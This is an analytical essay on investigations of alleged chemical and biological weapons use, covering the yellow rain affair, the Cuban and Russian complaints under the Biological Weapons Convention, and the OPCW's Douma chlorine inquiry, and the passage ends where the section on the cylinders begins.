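The laboratories disagreed most clearly about a yellow powder from Laos labelled C-168-81. The Minnesota laboratory found 143 parts per million of T-2 in it, the highest level it reported for any alleged attack. The US Army laboratory and Porton Down tested portions of the same powder and found none, although their methods should have detected a few parts per million.

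AFMIC explained the negative results by saying that the toxin had decayed in storage. This has some support, since a US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. Most of the samples that tested negative had also spent months on a shelf and had not been sent to Minnesota, so those results do not directly contradict Minnesota's. But Meselson and Robinson point out that pure T-2 is stable and that no experiment shows it breaking down under the two government laboratories' storage conditions. Rapid decay would also make the positive results harder to explain. The C-168-81 powder was seven months old when it was sent to Minnesota. Army experiments on monkeys found that HT-2, a breakdown product of T-2, was a useful sign of poisoning in blood serum for only about six hours, but most refugees from Laos gave blood weeks after the alleged exposure.

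### Controls and custody

A control is a sample from a person or place with no alleged exposure, tested the same way as the suspect samples. Without controls, nobody can tell whether a positive result comes from an attack, food or contaminated equipment. Contamination was a real risk at the Minnesota laboratory because it had published more than twenty papers in the previous four years on work with much larger amounts of trichothecenes. The laboratory said its controls were negative but did not adequately report how many it had tested, in what order or with what results. Tucker adds that officials never established whether the control subjects ate the same food as the alleged victims.

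The two most detailed later accounts disagree on whether any controls tested positive. Meselson and Robinson cite an internal 1987 AFMIC report that listed 146 people as controls, 24 of whom had tested positive. Katz and Singer report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every control was negative. Because both accounts give a total of 146, someone may have confused alleged victims with controls, but only the original laboratory records could settle the matter.

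The strength of a positive test as evidence depends on how many controls also tested positive. If 18% of alleged victims and 16% of controls tested positive, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and is almost no evidence of exposure. If everyone in a large, well-matched control group really tested negative, a positive result is strong evidence of exposure to the toxin, though not of how the exposure happened.

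Katz and Singer explain that AFMIC accepted a positive blood test only if either a urine test or a highly credible intelligence report of an attack supported it. A blood result accepted because of an intelligence report can't independently confirm that report.

Custody records were poor or missing. Refugees collected most of the samples themselves and gave them to relief workers or officials, so anyone along the way could have swapped or contaminated them. Katz and Singer accept this point, and it is one reason they do not conclude that the positive results came from deliberate attacks.

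### How false positives accumulate

Even a fairly good test can mislead when few samples contain the substance. Suppose that 5% of samples are contaminated, and that a test detects 90% of the contaminated samples (its sensitivity) but also gives a positive result for 5% of the clean ones (its false-positive rate). These figures are illustrative and do not describe any laboratory in the case.

| | Contaminated | Clean |
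|---|---|---|
| Samples (2,000 in total) | 100 | 1,900 |
| Positive in the first test | 90 | 95 |
| Positive again in a second, independent test | 81 | About 5 |

After the first test, 95 of the 185 positives, about half, are false. If a second laboratory with the same error rates retests those 185 samples, about 94% of the samples that test positive again are contaminated. This is why it helps to send portions of a sample to more than one laboratory, as the OPCW now does with its designated laboratories. A second laboratory does not help if someone contaminated the leaf in a refugee camp, because both laboratories would find the toxin.

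Random errors at a 5% rate would produce about four positives in 80 clean samples, but the Minnesota laboratory reported around thirty. Either the laboratory had a much larger problem, such as contaminated equipment, or many of these people had trichothecenes in their bodies.

Tucker reports that Meselson suggested the people who tested positive had eaten mouldy grain. Of 26 positive samples of blood, urine or tissue, 23 came from the end of the dry season, when food was scarce. Watson objected that T-2 toxin forms in high concentrations only after freezing and thawing, and that only one of 13 strains of the mould from Thailand had produced trichothecenes in the laboratory. Schiefer found moulds of the right type in Thailand but no toxins in his soil and plant samples. The food explanation is possible, but nobody has shown that it is right.

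### Pollen and bees

For three years American laboratories tested yellow spots for poisons without identifying what the spots were made of. Then, in January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down looked at one under an ordinary microscope and saw mostly pollen. Laboratories in at least five other countries confirmed the finding. Meselson and Robinson count at least 100 yellow spots and powders from alleged attacks, all mainly pollen. Katz and Singer object that some environmental samples contained no pollen, including some that had tested positive for the toxin T-2. Both statements can be true because some environmental samples were not yellow spots or powders.

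US officials argued that the Soviets had added the pollen to make the dried agent form a dust that would lodge in the lungs. Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture". But the dried spots did not tend to turn into dust.

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen in the spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots held the same mixture, even on the same leaf. A factory product would have been far more uniform. In April 1983 Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied Asian honeybees, heard a description of the spots and concluded that they were bee droppings.

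Unlike the Soviet factory, this idea was easy to test. Bees digest the inside of a pollen grain and excrete the shell, and the grains in the yellow rain samples were empty shells. The spots also matched fresh droppings in size, colour and mixture of pollen. Nobody knew, however, whether Asian honeybees defecated in large enough groups to produce something like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched bees near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes, while flying almost too high to see. The following month the joint US team also saw such showers, one of which fell on its doctor and interpreter. Hmong refugees who looked at bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison.

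Villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had already seen yellow showers in 1976. They called them yellow rain and feared that aircraft were dropping poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found no sign of illness, saw pollen under the microscope and attributed the showers to bees. They published their findings in 1977, four years before Haig's speech, so the findings could not have been a response to the American charge.

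This evidence establishes what the yellow spots were, including those in which Minnesota and Rutgers had reported toxins, but not what made people ill. Defenders of the charge asked why bees would defecate only on rebel villages, and why the reports fell off in 1983. According to Tucker, Meselson replied that people handed in samples when Americans came asking for them. Reports would therefore decline if the attacks had stopped, but also if there had never been any attacks and interviewers had become more sceptical. The bee theory does not cover Afghanistan, where such mass flights are unknown. But Robert Gates, at his 1991 confirmation hearing to head the CIA, called the agency's allegation about Afghanistan "false".

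### What the UN experts could establish

In December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted by 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to send experts to investigate. The Secretary-General's standing mechanism did not yet exist, so the group was formed for this case alone. Ezmat Ezz, an Egyptian general, led it. The group reached no firm conclusion in its first year, and the Assembly extended its mandate for a second.

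The U.S. State Department's *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982) reproduces the UN experts' final conclusions. The experts could visit Thailand and Pakistan but none of the places where the attacks had allegedly occurred, so they could not collect their own samples or look for spent munitions there. Most of the people they examined had left the scene long before. Two Hmong refugees said the yellow powder had touched them only two weeks earlier, but their skin complaint was a fungal infection at least three months old, and their blood contained no detectable trichothecenes.

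Most of the samples the group analysed contained no detectable chemical weapon. The group accepted that trichothecenes in the blood of alleged victims would be consistent with exposure, but it could not tell whether they came from an attack or a natural source. It also could not establish "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the samples in the governments' submissions came from places that had suffered chemical attacks. It found alternative explanations likely for many of the allegations. It thought the evidence was stronger for the use of some toxic material in the Hmong areas of Laos and of irritants in Afghan water tunnels. Overall, the group "could not state that these allegations had been proven", but it would not disregard the circumstantial evidence that someone had used a toxic substance in some instances.

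The group finished in December 1982, soon after the US Army laboratory had begun its retests and months before Seeley suggested bees as the explanation. Without access to the sites, it was unlikely to settle the matter either way, so its result should hardly have changed anyone's mind. But Barry Erlick, a US defence intelligence analyst, told Tucker that the Soviets had run little risk because they could block the investigation, and had learned from it that they could use toxins with impunity. People also disagreed about why the joint US team failed to confirm attacks. AFMIC held that the attacks had stopped before the team arrived, while Meselson and Robinson held that there had never been good evidence of them and that the results changed only because the methods had improved.

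### Whether any attacks took place

Katz and Singer conclude that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, though they say a definitive judgment is impossible. They divided the evidence into 12 blocks, ranked each for reliability and scored how well it fitted each hypothesis. They tried the method on a Soviet anthrax outbreak whose cause was already known, and on Sherlock Holmes stories. Knowing the answers may have influenced the scores in these tests. They admit that a researcher's bias can greatly affect the rankings, but critics can at least see which rankings to dispute.

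Meselson and Robinson conclude instead that nobody used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents such as tear gas. More than half of the interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets. Refugees brought out many samples of yellow spots, but nobody ever recovered an authenticated chemical munition. A retired CIA officer wrote that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers he and his colleagues had questioned knew anything about such weapons. Haig's report also relied on a Lao pilot who had told American officials that he fired rockets whose smoke he took to be poison. A US Air Force pilot had already questioned the Lao pilot again and judged poison very unlikely, but the telegram recording that judgement was secret.

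Tucker is more cautious. He thinks the two main supports of the American case, the refugee accounts and the samples, are in serious doubt, but he still regards the affair as a mystery. He suggests that Vietnamese forces may have used an unidentified incapacitating chemical, since a 1969 US military memorandum had described four incidents of that kind.

Little evidence still supports the specific charge that yellow rain was a Soviet toxin weapon. The lack of recovered munitions is also strong evidence against the claim of hundreds of lethal rocket attacks. It is weaker evidence against a few small attacks with some other chemical, because no neutral investigator ever searched the sites.

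### Lessons for later investigations

Most of the advice from Meselson and Robinson concerns method. Investigators should avoid leading questions, interview witnesses again and check their accounts against those of other people present. A second laboratory should confirm any trace of poison, and outside experts should see the hypothesis early enough to criticise it. Early outside criticism would have saved the most trouble here, because a bee specialist recognised the spots from a description alone.

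Tucker puts more weight on who investigates. He wants a trained team, independent of the accusing government, that can reach the site quickly and follows methods agreed before any dispute begins. He would also match the standard of proof to what the accusation is meant to achieve. If a government only wants to voice concern or justify an inspection, its charge should be more likely true than not. If it wants other states to impose sanctions, its evidence should approach the standard of a criminal trial.

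Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended speaking out on weaker evidence. He told Tucker that the case might not have been enough to convict, but that waiting for scientific proof would have endangered thousands of people. This approach leads to more false accusations. *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature* (1992) notes that a lower standard exposes innocent countries to punishment, and that nobody can minimise wrongful accusations and missed violations at the same time. Tucker's two standards ease the conflict, provided that a government voicing a concern doesn't present it as a proven fact. Haig didn't meet that condition in Berlin, where he told his audience that the United States had physical evidence, although it had only one unconfirmed test.

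Officials also claimed to hold compelling secret intelligence. Tucker argues that a government making so serious a charge must be ready to publish its evidence, even at some risk to its sources, and that those who say the secret evidence exists must now prove it. The government refused his requests to declassify the intelligence.

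## Meetings and votes under the Biological Weapons Convention, 1997 and 2022

When the United States made its yellow rain charge in 1981, BWC members had agreed that they could meet to discuss a complaint, but not how to run the meeting. They worked out a procedure in 1986 and 1991. Both complaints made under it have accused the United States, and neither resulting meeting produced a finding. Cuba's complaint in 1997 concerned one flight and a real crop pest, while Russia's in 2022, which also named Ukraine, concerned the purpose of years of laboratory work.

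### Cuba's complaint

On 21 October 1996 a US State Department aircraft crossed Cuba, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. The aircraft was normally used to spray herbicide on drug crops, and the crew of a Cuban airliner thought they saw it spraying something. On 18 December the Cuban authorities found the first signs of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that feeds on crops, in the region the aircraft had flown over.

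In *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), the verification research group VERTIC summarised Cuba's reasoning. The insect comes from Asia, and nobody had found it in Cuba before. It had already reached Haiti and other Caribbean countries, but the outbreak was 600 kilometres from the part of Cuba nearest to any of them. Cuban scientists also said they could date the start of the infestation to about the time of the flight.

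Cuba first asked Washington for an explanation. The Americans replied in February 1997 that their pilot had noticed the airliner, was not sure its crew had seen him, and had switched on a smoke generator to show where he was. In May they added that the plane could not have sprayed anything because the tank that normally held spray had been full of fuel for the long flight. Cuba's Permanent Mission to the United Nations (1997) responded with a technical report on the American account in its *Lettre datée du 26 juin 1997, adressée au Secrétaire général*. Four days later Cuba asked for a formal consultative meeting.

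The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 members that met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, chaired by the British ambassador Ian Soutar. Cuba and the United States each presented their case and then added to it. The other members disagreed about what the meeting had achieved. Some thought it had not had enough time to resolve everything that was unclear, while others thought members had met their duty to consult by holding it.

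They agreed on a second stage, in which any member could send written comments by 27 September, including the views of its technical experts. Soutar and six vice-chairmen, from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, would then try to clear up what they could, and Soutar would report by the end of the year.

Members kept the later papers confidential. Outsiders know of them mainly through Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at BWC meetings since 2009. He described the case first in a magazine article (Zanders (2022), *Treaties are like Roses*) and then in a longer study of both complaints (Zanders (2023), *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*). Twelve states sent comments. On 15 December, Soutar wrote to all members that it had not been possible to reach a definitive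 conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. He also thought the case showed why the treaty needed the verification protocol that members were then negotiating.

On 28 August, the day after the meeting closed, Farmers Weekly's *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997) reported that the claims had been dismissed, although the members had not dismissed them. The same article mentioned that Soutar's final report was still to come.

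### What the timing could prove

By the end of the August meeting, both sides agreed that the plane had crossed Cuba and released something visible, and that a new pest had appeared about eight weeks later. Soutar said it was not possible to draw a "direct causal link" between the flight and the insects.

How much the timing proves depends on how often such flights took place. If the plane had dropped insects, an outbreak would probably have appeared beneath its route within two months. If the pest had arrived naturally, the outbreak would have followed a flight only by chance. If spray planes crossed the region once every five years, a natural outbreak would have about a 1 in 30 chance of starting in the two months after a flight, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 30. If they crossed every two months, every outbreak would follow a flight, so the ratio would be one and the timing would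 prove nothing. These frequencies are invented, and the meeting's report gives no real figure.

Even a likelihood ratio of 30 would not have settled the matter for everyone. An observer who initially thought the charge 1% likely would move to 23%, and one who started at 50% would move to 97%. Hindsight is also a problem, because Cuba looked for a cause after it found the insects. With so many ships, imported plants, storms and aircraft reaching the island, something suspicious would probably have come shortly before any outbreak.

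The distance from the nearest infested country counts a little in Cuba's favour, although an insect that travels on shipped plants can start an outbreak near any port. The estimated starting date also fits Cuba's account, but such dates are usually calculated from the size and spread of the insect population, so they depend on an assumed rate of reproduction. A smoke generator would explain what the airliner's crew saw, and a tank full of fuel would have made spraying impossible, but both claims rested on the word of the accused government, the United States.

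Zanders suggests that the United States could have asked for an independent DNA analysis to find out where the insects came from. A match with insects in Haiti would have supported natural spread, though someone could also have collected insects there. An early inspection of the plane's tank and fuel records would have tested the American explanation more directly, but by August ten months had passed. Cuba asked the meeting for an investigation, and the United States opposed it, saying that it had already explained itself. Cuba then dropped the matter, although it could have asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate because it was alleging actual use. On the public evidence, Cuba's charge was an unproven suspicion, and Soutar's letter was a fair account of its status.

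### Russia's complaint

Russia had spent years criticising US-funded laboratories in former Soviet states, and it stepped up this criticism after invading Ukraine in February 2022. It raised the laboratories in the Security Council three times before asking the United States about them under the BWC. On 13 June it sent Washington a list of questions with documents attached and asked for answers within ten days. The Americans replied on the tenth day that the documents were unreadable or nearly so, and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia rejected this five days later, and the next day it requested a formal consultative meeting. A government that mainly wanted answers would more likely have sent better copies, although Russia could reasonably have suspected the Americans of stalling.

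The meeting opened on 26 August for procedural business, and the substantive discussion ran from 5 to 9 September, chaired by György Molnár of Hungary. It was closed to the public, and nobody kept summary records. But members could publish their own papers, and more than 70 are available, so outsiders can follow the argument much better than they could in 1997.

Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, sorts Russia's case into four subjects:

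- a US patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories, which Russia said had little to do with the main diseases found in Ukraine
- a Turkish Bayraktar drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- money that Ukraine had received from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon

Each of these could belong to a weapons programme, but each also has an ordinary explanation. A patent does not show that anyone has built the invention. A laboratory may need samples of a disease that is rare in its country to recognise an imported case. A sprayer on a drone is much less worrying without evidence of something dangerous to put in it. As for the money, Ukraine and the Pentagon had signed an agreement in 2005 on keeping pathogens and expertise out of weapons programmes. It grew out of a US effort,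 begun in 1991, to secure what was left of the Soviet arsenal. Pentagon money in Ukrainian laboratories is therefore about equally likely whether the charge is true or false.

Russia said it had captured secret papers in the laboratories. According to Zanders, many of the documents describing projects, funding and contractors had been on public websites for years, including the US embassy's site in Kyiv. A government hiding a weapons programme would be unlikely to publish its project list, though publication doesn't prove that the work was harmless.

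The US and Ukrainian experts answered that the programme supported public health laboratories, disease monitoring and safer handling of dangerous microbes. They argued that Article X of the BWC encourages such cooperation. Russia had also called the destruction of microbe samples at the start of the invasion an attempt to hide evidence. Zanders says the Ukrainian scientists were following advice from the World Health Organization, which feared that fighting or untrained soldiers could cause a release. But the destruction makes it harder to check what the laboratories had held.

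Russia's charge, as presented, was unsupported, but its motive for making it is harder to establish. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, later argued that Russia must have known the programme was peaceful because it had taken part in similar cooperation for nearly two decades. That is a good reason to doubt Russia's sincerity, though Russia would not have learned everything about the projects in Ukraine from those on its own territory.

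### Two closing statements

The members' agreed report contains one sentence on the result: "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome of the Formal Consultative Meeting." Each side gave its own account of the result. The Russian position below comes from the closing speech by Konstantin Vorontsov, Russia's head of delegation, as Zanders quotes it, and from the joint statement the Russian Foreign Ministry published. The American position comes from Price.

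| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Were the questions answered? | The "overwhelming majority" of its claims had "gone unanswered" | US and Ukrainian experts had "unambiguously explained" their work |
| What did other states think? | Seven states joined Russia in saying that questions remained | More than 35 of the 42 countries that spoke had noted the importance of such cooperation |
| What should happen next? | Members should go beyond consultation and use every instrument in the treaty, including Article VI | The United States would go on helping its partners |

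Both statements are weaker than they look. Russia and its co-sponsors complained that they had not received "exhaustive" explanations that could "completely allay the doubts". No accused state could meet that standard if the accuser decides when the doubts are gone. The American count covers countries that praised health cooperation, which a country could do without taking a view on the Russian charge.

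Price also accused the Russians of handing selected delegations a draft joint statement, with conclusions about the meeting, before the United States and Ukraine had begun their presentations. Zanders similarly reports that on the first day of the September session, delegates found Russia already seeking co-sponsors for a text deploring the outcome. Belarus presented the text on the last day. Both accounts come from people close to the accused side, but they are consistent with each other and with the published timetable. Diplomats often draft conclusions early, so early circulation alone proves little. The draft's content does count against Russia, which was already deploring the result of a discussion that had barely started.

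### The Security Council vote

On 24 October 2022 Russia filed its complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, with a dossier of about 310 pages. Lentzos found that the dossier contained the same information members had already seen in Geneva.

Russia also submitted a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry made up of all fifteen Council members. The investigators would therefore have included Russia, which made the accusation, and the United States, one of the accused states, but not Ukraine, the other accused state. The commission was to report by 30 November, 28 days after the vote and two days after the start of the BWC's Ninth Review Conference. The draft did not name a chair or specify how the commission would work.

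Zanders points out that UN investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to visit the laboratories, even in areas under Russian occupation. Russian forces had controlled some of the sites for months, so anything they handed over or left in place had no reliable chain of custody.

Before the vote, a UN disarmament official repeated that the organisation knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Zanders thinks this carried great weight with the Council. The statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the official also said that the UN had neither the authority nor the technical means to investigate. Without them, the UN would probably not have known of a programme even if one existed. Russia made much the same objection, arguing that the UN was relying on Ukrainian declarations it could not check. The objection was sound, but it was not evidence for Russia's own accusation.

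The Council voted on 2 November. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), gives the result:

| Vote | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| For | 2 | China, Russia |
| Against | 3 | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstaining | 10 | Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

The draft needed nine votes in favour. The ten elected members had agreed to abstain together, for reasons ranging from lack of evidence to fear of setting a bad precedent. Afterwards the Russian delegate said his country would "retain our questions". Thomas-Greenfield said the Americans and Ukrainians had already debunked every allegation in Geneva.

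Lawyers and diplomats have disagreed about whether the three votes against were vetoes. The Council's president announced that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes". In The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022), Zanders concluded from this wording that the Council had treated the matter as procedural, which would mean no veto applied. The wording doesn't show this, because the draft got two votes and would have needed nine on any kind of question. Lawyers generally regard a decision to investigate as a matter of substance, and Zanders reports that the legal experts of at least one permanent member took that view. The disagreement will matter if a future complaint wins nine votes and a permanent member opposes it.

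### The duty to abstain

Russia and the United States were on opposite sides of the complaint, and both voted. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a Security Council member to abstain only if it is a party to a "dispute", not merely a "situation", and the Council is acting under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, not Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace. These limits come from a wartime bargain between the Americans and British, who held that no state should judge its own case, and the Soviet Union, which resisted any limit on its veto.

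The argument that both countries should have abstained is fairly strong. The Charter's express power to investigate disputes is in Chapter VI, the draft resolution did not mention Chapter VII, and two governments that disagree about whether one of them has broken a treaty are in a dispute by any normal definition. Against this, one could argue that the Council discussed the complaint under an agenda item called "Threats to international peace and security", which suggests Chapter VII.

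A broader objection is that the rule has lapsed through neglect, after only about a dozen abstentions in the UN's early years. In 1976 France vetoed a resolution on its quarrel with the Comoros over the island of Mayotte. When other members protested, France replied that the Council had for years let interested states vote. However, governments have never stopped invoking the rule, so it is hard to argue that they abandoned it by common consent. In February 2022, for example, Norway said that Russia should have abstained on a resolution about its invasion of Ukraine.

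Even if the rule is still law, the Council has to apply it, and the International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. The permanent members claim a veto over that decision too, so one accused of a violation could block it and keep voting. Some lawyers argue that the veto cannot extend this far, because the duty to abstain would then never bind the five states for which it matters most. The Council has never held a formal vote on the question.

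Nobody at the meeting on 2 November raised the duty to abstain, and applying it would not have changed the result. If Russia and the United States had abstained, the vote would have been one in favour, two against and twelve abstentions. The rule could matter if nine members wanted an inquiry and only the accused state's veto would block it, but in 2022 France and Britain could still have used their vetoes.

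### How one objection becomes "unresolved"

In Geneva no state needed a veto to prevent a conclusion. Suppose that a chairman tries to draft a conclusion to a disputed complaint:

| Proposed conclusion | Who can be expected to object |
|---|---|
| The charge is correct | The accused |
| The charge is baseless | The accuser |
| Independent experts should investigate | An accused state that fears an inquiry or thinks it has answered enough, as the United States did in 1997 |
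| The matter is closed | The accuser |

Any member can remove a sentence from the report by objecting to it, so the chairman is left with what nobody disputes: who attended, who spoke, and that the members followed the correct procedure. This happened in both 1997 and 2022. The 2022 report repeats, almost word for word, two passages of the 1997 report, in which members welcomed the efforts of both sides to clarify their positions and noted that the consultation had followed the agreed rules. The members adopted the 2022 report by consensus, and it recorded that they had not reached consensus on the dispute itself.

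A state that prevents a conclusion can later cite the lack of one in its favor. At a BWC working group in August 2023, Russia argued that its questions were still pending and needed answers because the 2022 meeting had ended without consensus. It added that a state could begin the Article V procedure as often as it liked. The lack of consensus can also weaken the accuser's case. Ghana gave the lack of consensus in Geneva as one of its reasons for not supporting an investigation.

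An accuser can make agreement even harder by adding to its accusations. Zanders reports that while Ukraine and the United States answered the questions they had received, the Russian delegation kept raising new ones. Even if they had answered all the earlier questions, others would have remained open on the final day.

### Whether consensus protects the accused

A serious argument for the consensus rule is that it protects innocent states with few allies. Without it, a powerful accuser with more allies could get such a state condemned, because governments often vote with their allies and most delegates at a BWC meeting cannot judge a microbe collection or a patent for themselves. Zanders would prefer decisions by a qualified majority, but he concedes that such a vote would produce a collective judgement rather than a statement of fact.

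Consensus prevents a wrongful condemnation, but it also protects a guilty state and prevents an innocent one from being cleared. In 2022 it kept Ukraine and the United States from being cleared. By Lentzos's count, 42 other states rejected the charge against them, and only Russia asserted outright that they had broken the treaty. Yet the result was the same as if the meeting had been evenly divided.

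A vote might not have cleared Ukraine and the United States either. Members had adopted the rules of the 2016 review conference for the meeting, so a vote was probably available as a last resort. If the 1996 voting rule still applied, a conclusion would have needed 45 votes. Lentzos's figures, with the two accused states added, put 44 states on their side. At least two of those, Croatia and Greece, are not on the list of participants; they are counted because the Czech Republic rejected the charge on behalf of the European Union. The accused would therefore have needed at least three more votes from the many states that had stayed silent or taken no side.

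The voting rule also gives accused states some protection without consensus. A condemnation would need two thirds of the votes cast, so an accused state is safe if more than a third of those voting side with it, or if enough members abstain. Only a state with very little support would need consensus, which lets it block a condemnation by objecting.

The Security Council vote was one real test of a body that did not need unanimity, and the accuser won only one vote besides its own. That is mildly reassuring, but the accused included one of the most powerful countries in the world. A small state accused by the United States or China might fare very differently, especially if no independent experts had first established the facts. A consensus rule therefore matters most to an innocent state without allies when the body has no investigators, as is still true of the BWC.

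### The treaty since 2022

The dispute continued at the Ninth Review Conference, which opened four weeks after the Council's vote. Russia would not accept any text that mentioned the outcomes of the consultative meeting and the vote, and other states blocked the wording Russia wanted on Articles V and VI. The conference therefore produced no final declaration reviewing how the treaty was working. Members barely managed to agree on a programme of work up to the next conference.

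That programme included the working group on strengthening the treaty, where Russia brought up the Ukrainian laboratories again in August 2023. When the chair objected that this was not on the agenda, Russia submitted its questions as a working paper, so the group had to consider them.

Two years later, in August 2025, the group was still negotiating. The meeting of BWC members that December was purely procedural and did not change how they handle complaints. The Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027. Cuba, Russia, China, India, Brazil and Mexico have each cited at least one of these disputes in calling for investigation or verification mechanisms, and Soutar recommended a protocol as early as 1997. But members also decide on new mechanisms by consensus, so any government that expects to be investigated can block them.

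## The investigation of the Douma attack in Syria

On the evening of 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apartment block in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that the Syrian army was trying to recapture. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) recounts that researchers counted at least 34 bodies in videos and photographs from the building. Survivors described an overwhelming smell of chlorine. The rebels negotiated their surrender the next morning. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian military sites on 14 April, a week before inspectors reached the building.

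President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. According to The New Arab's *OPCW says Syrian regime to blame for deadly 2018 Douma chlorine attack*, the government accused rebels and rescue workers of bringing in dead bodies and filming them, or alternatively argued that a strike had hit an Islamist chemical weapons factory. Its ally Russia also said the attack was staged.

The case went to the OPCW, which has inspectors and laboratories, and whose members can outvote an objector. Unlike the BWC meetings, the investigation reached a definite finding, but it took nearly five years. Syria, Russia and several academic critics rejected the finding.

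### One team for the chemical, another for the culprit

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission for Syria could determine whether someone had used a chemical as a weapon, but not who. From 2015, a Joint Investigative Mechanism run by the UN and the OPCW was responsible for identifying the user. The Irish Times' *Syrian air force blamed for deadly chlorine attack in Douma* (2023) reports that the mechanism closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension. When people died in Douma a few months later, no international team had a mandate to say who was responsible.

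In June 2018 a special session of the OPCW's Conference in The Hague, where Russia had no veto, voted to have the Technical Secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The new mandate covered cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint mechanism had issued no report. The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019.

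Syria refused to recognise the team. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh*, its ambassador to the OPCW, Atieh (2023), called the 2018 decision illegitimate because members had "imposed" it by a vote in which only 82 of 193 supported it. This objection is weak because the CWC allows the Conference to decide by two thirds of those voting. Russia's argument that the Conference had exceeded its powers is more serious, because the treaty contains no instruction for the Secretariat to name culprits. The Conference relied on its general duty to oversee the treaty and review compliance. That seems a reasonable basis for a team that only reports facts, though lawyers can disagree about it, and a flaw in the mandate would not change what happened in Douma.

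The Fact-Finding Mission published its final report on 1 March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, and judged that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. According to DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019), the mission assigned no blame because its mandate did not cover this, although the OPCW itself had the power to do so by then.

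In practice, it was hard to separate the question of whether chemical weapons had been used from the question of who had used them. The mission asked engineers whether two gas cylinders found at the scene could have been dropped from an aircraft. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace over Douma, so if the cylinders had been dropped from an aircraft, there were very few possible suspects.

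### What the investigators had to work with

There were two yellow cylinders, one on the roof of the apartment block where people had died and the other on a bed in an empty building elsewhere in the town. Inspectors reached the apartment block on 21 April, 14 days after the attack, and the other building on 25 April, 18 days after it. Russian officers had visited the apartment block on 9 April, and Russian military police later guarded both sites. Photographs show that someone turned the rooftop cylinder and removed most of the metal frame beside it before the inspectors arrived. The dead had already been buried, so the inspectors could not examine them. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame* says that Russia and Syria probably tried to impede the investigation.

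The identification team never entered Syria. Its report (OPCW, 2023) describes repeated requests for access and information that went unanswered. Syria had told the OPCW in 2018 that it was keeping the cylinders in a "secure location", but reported in July 2021 that an airstrike had destroyed them.

The team therefore relied heavily on what the earlier mission had collected. It had data on 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and it hired ten outside experts and specialists. Some samples had a long and imperfect history, but part of that history helps the case against Syria, because forces with no motive to plant evidence of a chlorine attack held the sites between the surrender and the inspectors' visit. If rebels faked the chemical traces, they must have done so in the first hours.

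### Traces of chlorine

Some parties to the conflict had alleged that the attackers used a nerve agent. In July 2018 the investigation's interim report found possible signs of chlorine but no evidence of sarin or anything similar, according to Al-Bab (2019). Findings that support an accusation are stronger evidence when they come from an investigation that can also contradict the accusers.

Chlorine gas reacts away within hours, so two weeks after the attack chemists looked instead for the compounds it leaves behind in concrete, wood and fabric. Phenols can pick up chlorine atoms one at a time. Household bleach can attach three, but no published research has shown it attaching a fourth, which requires the more reactive chlorine gas. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound in concrete from the room below the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and wall paint near the cylinder on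 the bed. Some old pesticides also contain this compound, but only alongside larger amounts of a five-chlorine compound, which the laboratories did not find.

Conifer wood samples from the basement of the apartment block and from the bed contained two particular chlorinated compounds, and chlorine gas is the only single chemical known to produce both. Someone might have been able to imitate this result with acid and bleach, but they would have had to treat whole pieces of furniture, rinse them between treatments and guess which pieces inspectors would sample. Scientists had not yet described this pair of compounds in 2018.

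The traces were also distributed as expected from a heavy gas. They were strongest near the rooftop cylinder and weak in the street, and wood at floor level had absorbed more chlorine than wood two metres up. A control sample of concrete from 20 metres along the street had no reportable amount, but a single control is limited evidence.

Atieh asked where the team had got two extra samples and whether their chain of custody was intact. One was a copper wire that the OPCW's own inspectors had collected and stored. The question is fairer for the other, the apartment-block concrete that contained the four-chlorine compound, because an unnamed third party had collected it on 8 April. The team says it reconstructed the sample's custody up to its arrival at a laboratory in July, but outsiders cannot check this. The finding of chlorine at the apartment block does not depend on that sample, because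 inspectors had taken the basement wood themselves.

### The cylinders

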